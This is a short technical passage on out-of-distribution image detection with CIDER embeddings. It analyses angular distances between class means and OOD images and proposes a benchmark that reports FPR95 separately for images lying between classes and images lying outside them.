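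With CIDER alone, it is less clear whether the OOD images lie in the gaps between classes. On average, the class means are about 96° apart and the OOD images are about 59° from the nearest one. That is further than a midpoint between two means, which would be about 48° from each, but still close enough to lie among several classes. The averages therefore don't show whether adding the outliers moved these images out of the gaps or pushed images that were already outside further away.

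A benchmark could distinguish the two by running a position test on each image's embedding and reporting FPR95 separately for gap and outside images. It would have to label the images using one fixed network, before any retraining. Otherwise, a method could lower its number of missed gap images just by moving their embeddings out of the gaps, even if the detector still accepted those images.
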